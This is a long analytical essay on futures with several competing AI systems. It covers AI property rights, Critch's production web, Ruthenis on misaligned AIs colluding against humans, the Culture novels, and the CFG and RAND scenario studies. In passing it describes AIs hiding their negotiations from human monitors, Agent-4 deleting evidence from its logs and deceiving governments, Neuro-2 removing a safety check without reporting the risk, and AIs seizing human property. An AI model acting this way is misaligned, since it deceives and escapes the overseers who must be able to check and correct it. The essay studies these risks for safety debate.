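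The em era may last only a year or two, with an economy that doubles every few weeks. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience two years as about two thousand, so it might consider its institutions ancient when humans still considered them new. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that all humans soon have to retire, though collectively they are rich and quickly get richer. Their wealth comes from what they own. But while a human investor slept for eight hours, a typical em trader would experience eleven months in which to act, so humans would have to rely on agents they could hardly supervise.

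### Owners who can't follow the market

Human investors fare much worse in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005). Early in the story, the inventor Manfred Macx sets up companies that run as software and own one another. Over the following decades, such businesses and other machine minds develop Economics 2.0, a form of trade so complicated that people can take part only by altering their minds until little about them is human. Its participants take apart the inner planets to build computers, and the humans who refuse to change become refugees farther from the Sun.

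Stross's corporations can dispossess people without bearing them a grudge, because they are better at acquiring resources and ownership gives little protection to someone who can't understand the contracts. The novel also shows how a market can still have many competitors after it has stopped serving the people who started it.

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) sketches a dozen possible futures, including a libertarian utopia in which humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligent machines share the Earth under strong property rights. Some zones are only for machines, some are only for humans, and the rest are mixed. Human landowners can live in luxury after selling a little land to the machines. The map resembles the one in *Reign of Steel*, but here a zone can grow through land purchases, without a war. Tegmark doesn't consider the humans safe, because the machines could stop respecting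 their property.

### Would the strong respect older claims?

Hanson had already offered a reason for hope in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would care less about the inhabitants' opinions than about whether anyone would steal their savings. Hanson compares those inhabitants to machines far more capable than people. The machines would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covered humans, even a modest income could buy a comfortable life in the machines' rich economy.

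*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that, in principle, machines that wanted people to get what they want would be far better than machines that merely traded with people. Hanson answers in *Chalmers Reply #2* that proving the values of every future generation of machines would take extremely strict controls, and that it would be easier for each generation to pay the next to preserve specific loyalties. A reader objects that property is only a social convention, so the payments are safe only while the younger generation accepts it.

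In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to explain why they would accept it. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, points out that Alaska has roughly $1 trillion of wealth outside federal ownership. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and Alaska couldn't win a war against them. Assadi argues that they hold back mainly because every other owner would fear being next and stop investing. Soviet industrial output fell by about 80 percent after the Bolsheviks' confiscations, though the country was also fighting a civil war.

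A simple model shows how large the fear has to be. Suppose that humans own a share *h* of all wealth and that AIs could seize it without a fight, dividing it in proportion to what each already has. Suppose also that the seizure adds a probability *q* that any given AI will later lose everything in the same way. The AIs have 1 − *h* if they respect human property and an average of 1 − *q* if they don't, so seizure pays when

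*q* < *h*.

An added risk of slightly more than 1 percent is enough to protect humans if they own 1 percent of everything, but it has to be over 90 percent if they own 90 percent. Human property is therefore most exposed early on, when AIs have little to lose, and the danger is greatest if AIs become powerful before they become rich. This supports Assadi's proposal that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and hold property as they enter the economy.

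### Drawing the line at the useless

The strong might keep the protection of law for themselves and still rob the weak, if they could clearly tell the two groups apart. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, suggests an obvious way to do this, which is that AIs could confiscate the property of those who no longer produce anything and leave everyone else alone. For a productive AI, *q* would then be close to zero.

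Assadi answers that today's productive AIs will later become obsolete. If there were three grades of AI, all better than humans, the lowest would eventually have savings but no useful work, like the humans, so it would have good reason to oppose a rule against idle owners. This argument holds only while AIs expect better ones to replace them. Filan thinks continued progress is plausible but notes that it might eventually stop. An AI sure of staying at the top would have nothing to fear from the rule.

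Even that AI might need the others. If weaker systems did 40 percent of the work, they could strike after seeing what happened to the humans, or demand higher pay for the risk. Filan replies that the strongest AIs could destroy the strikers and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware, which human conquerors have never been able to do. Assadi then suggests that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own data centres first. This defence is much less reassuring because it depends on whether the owners of valuable computers can make them hard to break.

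Filan questions whether fear of a stronger successor would protect the weak, since humans don't spare pigs for fear that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi says that pigs have never kept a bargain with anyone, and that most people have never considered that something might overtake them, whereas AIs certainly will. Both differences are real, but many people who expect AI to overtake them still eat pork, which weakens the second.

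Assadi accepts that the argument would fail if one system outgrew the whole economy or if AIs could coordinate almost perfectly. Early in 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, Assadi put the chance of an intelligence explosion from software alone at 5 to 10 percent. AIs could coordinate through a jointly built enforcer like Consensus-1, which would let them agree on entirely new rules of ownership and trust one another to keep them. Assadi doubts that such enforcers would completely solve the problem, partly because of Gatlen's worry that the weaker party can't check the design.

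Weaker parties sometimes keep their property alongside stronger ones. Some Indian royal houses that predated British rule kept their lands until 1948, and companies as sophisticated as Amazon leave ice-cream sellers alone. But in Tasmania, settlers with far better technology suddenly met people with whom they shared no legal system, and took everything. Assadi concludes that AIs should join human institutions gradually, so that they come to depend on the same courts and markets as humans.

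### The dispute over owning galaxies

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related case in the *Virginia Law Review*, using formal models to argue that current law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that both sides have more to gain from trade. According to Assadi, their proposal relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour. It would therefore lose much of its force once machines could do everything more cheaply.

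Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, challenges the assumption that private property would last indefinitely, which he doubts even under normal conditions on Earth, let alone at the scale of galaxies. He is replying to an essay that expects great private fortunes and proposes heavy taxes on them, and he observes that such taxes are a mild way of not respecting property. This is a problem for Assadi, because a tax may frighten productive owners much less than confiscation. A legal tax of 5 percent of wealth each year would leave idle owners who spent all their income with about 1 percent of their wealth after 90 years.

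*On Owning Galaxies* attacks the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies, and blames it on a lack of imagination. One reader defends the survival of property rights as one scenario among many, partly because AIs may continue to follow the specifications that their companies write. That is possible, but human property would then be safe because the AIs are obedient, and a market among them would add little protection.

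Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that humans could live indefinitely on the profits of a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start. In a later essay, Millidge notes that forecasts of private wealth after superintelligence also assume many AIs. Under a singleton, people would own only what it let them own. Investors who hope to own galaxies are therefore relying on a balance of power among AIs, which they rarely discuss.

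### Ruin without a culprit

Property can also fail to protect people without anyone confiscating it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a story by Critch (2021), software built to help managers becomes good enough to replace them, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and energy start trading mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than firms run by people. Eventually this group, which Critch calls a production web, can supply everything its members need.

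People do well at first. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and competition law in the story is designed to prevent harm to consumers, who seem better off than ever. Even company boards can't tell whether their firms are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone understands the danger, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until humans can't survive.

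In one of Critch's variations, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose business to more permissive ones. A much faster version begins with software organisations that broker deals for a digital currency. Early in its second year, three of them are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Everyone else dies, even though the three organisations keep fairly orderly relations and divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid fighting.

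The common cause is pressure to produce. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the rest. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, fixing one company's AI might only hand its business to a competitor. Critch recommends making individual systems care about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure on them, and thinks both are probably necessary.

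Since Critch wrote all the versions, their shared ending is poor evidence that real economies would reach it from every starting point. The story is weakest on ownership. People with shares in the firms or deeds to the farmland could in principle refuse to sell, so the plot works only if they lose control of their companies without noticing. The story is much more convincing about oxygen, because nobody owns the atmosphere and a firm can damage it without buying anyone's consent, just as Brisbane in *Reign of Steel* could risk its neighbours' safety.

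### How competition can favour co-operation

In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge questions whether fierce competition destroys everything except the drive to grow. Plankton face some of the fiercest competition anywhere, in water with few obvious niches, yet the ocean contains a huge variety of them. When one species of plankton succeeds, it creates openings for rivals, as also happens between predators and prey. No organism can be best at everything, because energy spent on one ability isn't available for another.

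Millidge also argues that competition produced human kindness. A group whose members help one another can beat the same number of individuals acting alone. Such a group has to deal with cheats, which gives anger and envy a purpose. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as honour and justice. AIs that faced similar problems might arrive at similar values.

The argument holds only if the systems have roughly equal power, since a system stronger than all the others combined doesn't need allies. They must also be able to gain from trade, communicate well, remember one another and punish cheating. Two systems that each pursue a single goal, one making paperclips and the other staplers, would have less to exchange than two people with many interests.

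The last condition is limited computing power. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft. A system that could calculate them would not need the rule, and might co-operate for centuries while checking each day whether betrayal had become worthwhile. Superintelligent systems seem especially unlikely to meet this condition, which makes it the weakest part of the argument.

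AIs might also merge instead of trading. Human empires stop growing partly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes, but an AI can send a copy of itself to do the general's job. Millidge suggests that this could produce enormous joint minds, and possibly a singleton, which would need values that made other minds want to join. Parts of such a mind might still start reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do.

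Millidge's later essay also gives the opposite argument. AIs that devote everything to expansion may outgrow those that spend some of their effort on people. Suppose that two groups start equal and one doubles its resources every month. The other gives 5 percent of its potential growth to human needs, so it manages 0.95 doublings. After *t* months, the first group is larger by a factor of

2^(0.05*t*).

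It is twice as large after 20 months and 32 times as large after 100. The generous group would need to get at least 5 percent back, perhaps because other systems preferred to trade with it. It could also wait until the competition was over to be generous, if people could wait that long. If human needs stayed fixed while the economy grew, meeting them would take a smaller fraction of the group's resources every month and hardly slow it down.

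Both sides may be partly right. Helping another productive system often brings something in return, so competition could preserve honesty and loyalty among AIs. But helping people who have nothing to offer brings a return only if third parties reward it. A society of AIs might therefore keep promises to one another, punish fraud and have something like friendship, while letting its obligations to humans lapse.

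### Evidence that could separate the two views

Vallinder and Hughes let language model agents give one another resources and passed the most successful agents' strategies on to the next generation. Some groups became more generous over the generations, which partly supports Millidge. But every agent could repay a gift, so the experiment couldn't show how competition affects care for the helpless. Researchers could add agents that can receive but never give, and let successful agents copy themselves. If competition erodes care for the helpless, gifts to the agents that can't give should dwindle even while gifts among the others increase. If co-operative habits are as general as Millidge hopes, some gifts to them should continue.

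They could then give the agents more time to calculate. If the agents stopped being generous when they reasoned for longer, their generosity was only a shortcut and would be unlikely to last among superintelligent systems. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw free-riding in OpenAI's reasoning models, which is weak evidence that longer reasoning does make agents less generous.

Real markets offer a more direct test of Critch's account. Early signs that it is right would include automated firms buying mostly from one another, firms with stricter human oversight losing customers, and governments weakening their rules to keep businesses from leaving. If customers and insurers preferred the more careful firms, or if regulators could raise standards without driving business away, the competitive pressure would be weaker than Critch fears. Quick profits and cheap goods would fit both accounts, because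 people in Critch's story are also delighted for the first few years.

A similar experiment could address the disagreement between Filan and Assadi. Agents would build up savings, become less productive as newer agents arrived, and vote on whether to confiscate the savings of those who had stopped working. Assadi's argument implies that agents who expect newer ones to overtake them will vote against confiscation, while those who expect to stay ahead will be more willing to vote for it. The agents would need to have been through many rounds of competition, because a model newly trained on human writing might protect the idle just because people have so often written that it should.

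## What a balance between systems does for humans

A stable order among superintelligent systems would not necessarily be good for people. The systems could respect one another's property and territory for centuries and still treat people very badly. In the fast version of Critch's story, three software organisations divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting, and every human dies.

### Where people end up

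The Culture's starships can run without humans. Banks gives the humans who live on them a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The humans can suggest adding parkland or taking a detour to watch a supernova, and even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen.

In *Reign of Steel*, people's fate depends on which AI controls the land they live on. The AI Berlin exterminates them with swarms of tiny robots, which do little damage to the environment. Denver and Vancouver treat them as disposable slaves, and Tel Aviv builds robot angels to convince its slaves that it serves God. London ignores people as long as they don't bother it, so the British Isles still have an organised human nation. The only other one is in the eastern United States. Its people believe they are holding out against the machines with the help of a computer they control, but the other AIs regard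 that computer as the region's ruler.

The human population falls from about 40 million at the end of the war to 31 million ten years later, or roughly 2.5 percent a year. The treaty's borders give some protection to people in London's zone, but they also leave Mexico City free to sterilise the people in its own. More people might have died if the treaty had worked perfectly, because conflict between the AIs slows the extermination and some of them secretly help human rebels against their rivals.

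The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, ends much more happily. People get household robots, a guaranteed income, fusion power and fast space travel, and eventually settle other galaxies, but they can never use the three quarters of space that belong to Deep-2 and Agent-4. Someone living on Earth would hardly notice the loss, though it matters greatly to anyone who wants as many good future lives as possible. The benefits also depend on nationality at first. Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies, and helps overthrow the governments of China and other authoritarian states, which realise too late that their own AIs have betrayed them.

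| Work | Relations between the systems | Position of humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Culture novels** | Long peace with occasional plots | Comfortable, free to leave, little power |
| ***Reign of Steel*** | Failing treaty and covert war | Extermination, slavery or a wary independence |
| **2026 scenario** | Treaty with a powerful enforcer | Prosperous, but with only a quarter of space |
| **Race ending of *AI 2027*** | Merger into one system | Nearly all dead |

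The last two rows both depend on an enforcer called Consensus-1. In the race ending, two AIs design it with nobody representing humanity, while in the 2026 scenario Elara-3 helps negotiate and design it. A strong enforcer makes the order last, but people do well only if someone who cares about them helps write the terms.

### How rivalry could protect people

Having several systems makes it more likely that at least one is aligned. An aligned system might then contain the others, and people could help it win. This is the main argument that a multipolar future would be safer for humans than a single system that nobody could correct.

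More systems also make it more likely that at least one is misaligned, which is why the 2026 scenario's author is unsure whether variety helps. Suppose each system has an independent 30 percent chance of being aligned. With three systems, the chance that at least one is aligned rises to 66 percent, but the chance that at least one is misaligned is 97 percent. The chance of a mixture is 63 percent, so whether variety helps depends mostly on how people fare in a world with both aligned and misaligned systems.

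If people do well when every system is aligned and badly when none is, three systems are better than one as long as people do well in a large enough fraction *q* of the mixed cases. When each system has a chance *a* of being aligned, the condition is

*q* > (1 + *a*)/3.

If *a*, the chance that a system is aligned, is 0.3, several systems are a better gamble than one only if people do well in more than 43 percent of mixed cases. If *a* is 0.9, the threshold rises to 63 percent, because a single system would probably have been safe anyway. Having several systems is therefore a better gamble when alignment is difficult than when it is easy.

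The chances may not be independent, though. Companies use similar training methods, and in the 2026 scenario Deep-2 descends from a model stolen from OpenBrain. If one flaw in those methods misaligned every system, three would be no safer than one. Competition may also lead companies to spend less on alignment. If racing lowered each system's chance of being aligned from 30 to 20 percent, people would be better off with three systems than with one built without a race only if they did well in more than about 61 percent of the cases where some systems were aligned and others weren't.

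In the scenario, competition also helps people by exposing problems early. NeuroMorph releases its Neuro-2 model under commercial pressure, and a hospital network uses it to update the software that dispenses medicine. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Investigators find that it had identified the risk and not reported it. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent, and Elaris eventually devotes 20 percent to alignment and control. One reader doubted that four deaths would provoke such a response, and guessed it would take about ten thousand.

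Human help can decide a contest between two systems even when people couldn't defeat either one alone. If a misaligned system has a strength of 100, an aligned one 90 and humanity 20, people can give the aligned system the advantage. But if both systems double in strength every month while humanity stays at 20, the gap between them grows to 20 after one month and 40 after two, when human help would no longer be enough to close it.

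Control of computing power helps for longer, because it also affects how fast a system grows. In the scenario, Elaris uses the computing power taken from OpenBrain to run more than 300,000 automated researchers to improve Elara-3, which is how the aligned side regains the lead. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that mutually powerful agents can settle into relations other than subjugation or eradication. That is reassuring for humans only while they or an ally have some power.

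### Why rivals might unite against people

Some people hope to control misaligned systems by having them supervise one another, since systems that have different goals should have little reason to protect each other. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* that such systems would still gain by acting together against humans and dividing what they took.

Ruthenis begins with two older arguments. One is that superintelligent systems would reason in increasingly similar ways, because some methods of reasoning are better than others. Each could then predict the others by looking at its own thinking. If it decided to join a conspiracy and share the gains honestly, it could expect the others to decide the same, so they might not need to communicate. This argument seems too strong, since two systems that reason the same way can still decide differently if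 one is much stronger or has a better opportunity to betray the other.

The other argument is that the systems could inspect each other's code and build a successor with a mixture of their goals. The argument assumes people haven't solved alignment, so they couldn't check whether the successor would serve them and couldn't safely join the agreement. Any of the systems could teach them how to check, but it would then have to share with one more party. If people monitored the systems' messages, the systems could hide the negotiations in odd phrasing or unusual programming choices.

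Ruthenis accepts both arguments but thinks a simpler one is enough: the powerful can talk to each other faster and more often than they can talk to the weak. The essay imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonise. The tribesman offers to guide one nation to valuable resources and lead the other into a trap. Both nations soon see what he is doing. They meet many times between his occasional visits, use his offer as a bargaining chip, and make counter-offers he never hears about. In the end they find a deal better than anything he could propose.

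One reader objected that real colonisers competed fiercely and often fought one another, while local peoples chose sides. The reader thought the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot and Susquehannock, partly because of the colonisers they allied with. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing their colonisers against each other. The reader had claimed only that outcomes varied a lot, so both could be right. Rivalry between powerful groups may help some weaker groups survive on better terms without making them safe.

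The same reader expected partly aligned systems to form a natural coalition around human interests, which would force the misaligned ones into a coalition of their own. Ruthenis assumes that no system cares about people for their own sake. If one does, and can keep up with the rest, it can negotiate for people at the same speed as their opponents. The 2026 scenario includes both coalitions. Agent-4 and Deep-2 unite despite their different goals, as Ruthenis expects, but they also have to bargain with Elara-3.

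Even without a friendly system, people might be able to divide a conspiracy by offering one of its members a guaranteed share of what the conspirators hope to win. Suppose two systems have a chance *p* of defeating humanity together and would split everything equally. Each can expect *p*/2, so a risk-neutral system should prefer any guaranteed share larger than that. Its partner could offer it more of the winnings, but even all of them would be worth only *p*. A guaranteed share slightly larger than *p* should therefore be enough to persuade one system to defect. That is just over 10 percent when *p* is 10 percent, but people might have to give away nearly everything when *p* is 90 percent.

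By this reasoning, Elara-3 could have tried to separate Agent-4 from Deep-2 by offering it 10 or 15 percent of space, much less than the 75 percent it conceded to both. Deep-2 might still have attacked alone, but presumably with less chance of success. Making the offer believable is harder. Agent-4 would have to trust people to hand over its share once the danger was over, and people would have to make the offer while they were still hard to defeat. Ruthenis also points out that people tend to offer small rewards, like two extra paperclips for a good day's work, to AIs that are negotiating with each other over whole star systems.

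Another reader suggested making conspiracies difficult through ordinary software design. A system would handle one narrow request, such as planning the next five minutes of a patient's treatment, and then lose all memory of it. Milliseconds later it might be checking whether a building was stable, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. Such a system would have little opportunity to bargain. But companies want agents that remember their work and act for days without help. The design also can't restrain a system like Agent-4 after it has escaped.

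### What favours aligned and misaligned systems

The 2026 scenario presents honesty as an advantage for aligned systems. When Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, Elara-3 can offer consistent evidence that it is aligned, while Agent-4 has to maintain a false story. Agent-4 deletes the worst evidence from its logs beforehand and draws attention to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. As a result, the government concludes only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The truth may come out eventually, but a misaligned system needs to confuse people only until it has escaped or become too strong to stop.

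Honesty can also help keep a system's successors aligned. Elara-2 reports its own behaviour truthfully, so its developers notice when it begins to drift and can correct the problem before they build Elara-3. The author warns that this process is fragile, because other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty.

An aligned system should also have more human support, which gives it chips, money and legal authority. Governments that consult Elara-3 make better decisions, while those that rely on Agent-4 or Deep-2 get advice that gradually works against them. But people have to recognise which system is aligned. Agent-4 wins over its host governments by telling them that America shut it down for refusing to help America dominate the world, a claim some of their leaders were already inclined to believe.

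Misaligned systems benefit from any field in which attack is easier than defence, such as biological weapons or hacking. Developers train their systems to be harmless, so an aligned system exploits these fields less. It also has a harder task because it must defend every important field, while an attacker can choose the weakest. If the defenders have a 90 percent chance of holding each of five fields, they have only a 59 percent chance of holding them all. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have won by exploiting such fields if Elara-3 hadn't been about to overtake them.

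Misaligned systems can also act without permission. Agent-4 helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals so that frightened governments will hand it more of their policing and cyberdefence. When caught, it claims that a user tricked it. Elara-3 would reject such a plan or ask its company and the government first. At the pace of research in *AI 2027*, waiting one day for an answer loses more than seven weeks of progress at the old speed. Governments could approve some defensive actions in advance, but each approval would reduce their control over the system protecting them.

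### The Culture as comfortable captivity

The Culture's Minds rarely have to wait for human approval, which makes them far better defenders than Elara-3. Critics of the novels object to what people have given up in return. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, observes that all power stays with the Minds. Horza, who fights the Culture in *Consider Phlebas*, tells one of its agents that her people are ruled by their machines.

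Influence can also be too gentle for people to notice. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends Gurgeh, a brilliant games player, to compete in an empire that awards power through an enormous game. A drone watches his values change as he speaks the empire's language. It has been told that people think and behave differently when they stop using Marain, the language the Minds designed for the Culture. In a 2010 interview published by Strange Horizons, Banks said he had meant Marain to be free of cultural bias while encouraging clear and even humane thinking, then joked that it wasn't neutral at all. Even if the Minds are shaping people for their own good, those people may be unable to judge how far their opinions are their own.

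Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Amputation of Destiny*, worries more about the presence of the Minds than about manipulation. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the children's help. People in the Culture play difficult games, but the results rarely change anything outside the game. If they want something, a Mind can get it for them. Yudkowsky finds it strange that these people don't grow into Minds, and asks whether readers would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds nearby. He suggests that superintelligent systems should either leave people room to make their own future or create new people who don't mind being overshadowed.

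A reader replied that people need the Minds to protect them from anyone who tries to seize power, as many have throughout human history. But a protector could prevent conquest without running everyone's home and designing their language, and could otherwise leave people to make their own mistakes. Serious mistakes, such as building a dangerous machine, can threaten others too, so even a modest protector would sometimes have to interfere.

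### A licence for unaccountable power

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, make a more political criticism. They focus on Special Circumstances, a secretive elite in a society that claims to value openness and equality. They compare its powers to a state of exception, in which a ruler suspends normal rules to deal with an emergency. Gurgeh, for example, believes his mission is to play the game, but the Minds use him to discredit it, and the empire collapses after its ruler dies.

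Boucher and McAvan argue that this arrangement appeals to technology leaders who expect AI to cause great disruption before it brings abundance. If the future is good enough, almost any harm on the way to it can seem justified. They quote Elon Musk calling himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calling the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future". These remarks show that the two men admire the Culture, but not that they admire its secret operations. Boucher and McAvan also cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who praised the Culture's values in connection with democracy and the rule of law. They accept that fiction doesn't determine what these leaders do, but think the leaders often miss Banks's irony.

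The criticism of Special Circumstances is stronger as a reading of the novels than as an explanation of Silicon Valley, and Banks partly agreed with it. In an interview in GamesRadar's *From The Archives*, he wished the Culture better reflected the principle that one shouldn't do such things. He told Strange Horizons that the Culture has to prove with statistics that its interventions generally do good. In *Look to Windward*, an intervention leads to civil war among a species called the Chelgrians. Banks said the Culture admits its guilt and uses the lesson to make later ones safer. This would make Special Circumstances more careful, but the Chelgrians who died had no say in the decision, and the organisation that took the risk presumably also judges the results.

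### Banks's own answer

When CNN asked Banks in 2008 whether he would like to live in the Culture, he answered "absolutely" and called it "my secular heaven", as quoted in *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008). He mentioned its drug glands, its control over pain and the freedom to change sex. But in The Courier's *Author Iain M Banks on latest Culture novel Surface Detail*, he compared the computers to capricious Greek gods who enjoy playing with human lives.

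Banks maintained that people in the Culture control their technology, because nobody has to work to avoid starving. He mainly meant control over one's own day, such as choosing when to check for messages. His critics are concerned with control over the direction of the whole society, which he hardly claims people have. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about life in the Culture and still think its people have lost something important.

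Banks has a better reply to Yudkowsky's complaint that people have nothing left to achieve. Artists in the Culture work for pleasure, even though almost any Mind could do better. People still enjoy chess, though computers have long been unbeatable at it. But being useful to others is harder to replace than being good at something, and Banks admits that people in the Culture need Contact's good works to feel useful. At its worst, he said, the Culture resembles a lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the villagers. Yudkowsky points out that the Minds could do those good works faster without human help.

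Having many Minds gives people somewhere else to go. A passenger who dislikes one ship can move to another or join the pacifists who split from the main Culture, whereas a single system that ruled everywhere could make leaving impossible. How much this freedom helps depends on the alternatives. In *Reign of Steel*, people who flee from Zaire's machines into Paris's zone escape extermination, but Paris enslaves people to build its radio telescopes.

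## What stories and scenarios can show about stability

Writers decide whether these works depict peace or war. To use the works as evidence about real systems, a reader needs to know what influenced that decision. Planners who write scenarios for governments often publish their methods, so their choices are easier to trace than a novelist's.

### Five storylines from 512 combinations

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. They listed 25 factors that might shape the development of AI, then kept nine that mattered to policymakers and seemed fairly independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether any developer is at least a year ahead of the rest.

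Nine questions with two possible answers each give 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. Twenty experts, none directly employed in the AI industry, commented on the drafts. The team chose not to give probabilities, so two peaceful endings out of ten would not mean a 20 percent chance of peace.

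The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five storylines with two endings each. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026 and many developers sell useful but narrow tools. In Big AI, a few companies control capable agents. In Diplomacy, a major accident slows development. In Arms Race, the American and Chinese governments compete, and in Take-off, AI speeds up its own development. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is already evidence against Plateau.

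The CFG team gives four examples of its rules for discarding combinations. Applied strictly, these rules would reduce the 512 combinations to 210, so the team made many of the remaining cuts by judgement. One rule removes worlds in which anyone can download a powerful model and nobody misuses it on a large scale. The team didn't consider such worlds unlikely, but thought misuse was more relevant to policy. As a result, the scenarios don't include a calm world with a large population of powerful systems.

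Another rule removes worlds that have a clear front-runner, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no global agreement. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, but the rule also seems to exclude a long Chinese lead by accident, because America has no lead when China is in front.

The choice of the nine questions matters even more for stability. The team left out decisive strategic advantage because it seemed a likely result of superintelligence. They defined it as the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by hacking military sites or greatly improving missile defences. The nine questions therefore don't cover whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, although a second power's survival could depend on it. The team also left out laboratory security and a sudden takeoff, which they thought mattered mainly through their effects on other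 factors. Both strongly affect how many systems come to exist.

The Arms Race storyline gained a stable ending during review. In the first draft, a race between governments led to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and stay divided for years without fighting, so the team wrote both endings. The reviewers' suggestion is a good reason to plan for a long rivalry, but it is evidence only that some experts found one plausible.

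In the charts that accompany the storylines, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The team chose these rates to match the stories, so the charts don't add independent support.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, describe eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and arrange the futures by who gains power and how centralised development is.

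| | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States gains** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| **Its adversaries gain** | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| **Both lose power** | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| **AGI development stops** | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The RAND team reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and experts on international politics. The team looked for high-impact futures, including improbable ones. The interviewees responded to a prepared list of futures, and one of these, The Corked Bottle, kept its name in the final eight scenarios. The interviewees might have proposed a rather different set without that list.

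After each scenario, the team lists the assumptions behind it, which helps show where stability comes from. In the scenario where democracies lead, defences keep pace with new weapons, so AGI can spread among allies without upsetting the military balance. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes control of AI development and stops the technology from spreading. The two scenarios also differ in how much America depends on its allies, but the offence-defence balance seems to explain much of the contrast. Cost is similarly important in two other scenarios. AGI is expensive in Cold War 2, which leaves two main powers, and cheap in The Wild Frontier, where states, companies and criminals all have it.

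Cold War 2 ends with the United States and China roughly equal, armed and not at war. RAND classifies this as a gain for America's adversaries because America has lost its clear lead. Someone who fears a single power ruling the world might see it as a partial success. RAND considered adding a category for futures in which both sides gain equally, but left it out because when both sides gain, one tends to gain more.

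Of the eight futures, only The AGI Coup treats AI systems as independent powers, and in it they work together against humans. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they assume collusion on a larger scale than any experiment has shown. In the other seven, AI mainly serves states, companies or other human groups. None of the eight explores a balance among independent AI systems, so they offer no evidence on whether such a balance would last.

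### A contest that began with peace

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Entrants had to describe the world in 2045, at least five years after AGI arrived. The rules required that the United States, the European Union and China had kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, that there had been no major war or global catastrophe, and that the world's future was bright. Each entry included a timeline, two short stories about daily life and answers to a set of questions.

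One can judge an ending as evidence by asking how likely the writer would have been to choose it if reality were going to turn out differently. Bayes's rule makes this exact. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Every valid entry depicted a peaceful 2045, whether or not peace among great powers with AGI is realistic. Peaceful entries were therefore equally likely in either case, and even a thousand of them would not change the odds that such peace is realistic.

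The explanations in the entries can still be useful. Entrants answered questions about how their world had avoided arms races, how its people had kept AGI safe, and whether one system was much stronger than the others. If a hundred inventive people all skipped the same step, such as verifying a treaty between rivals, that step would probably be hard in reality too.

### What happens when other people choose

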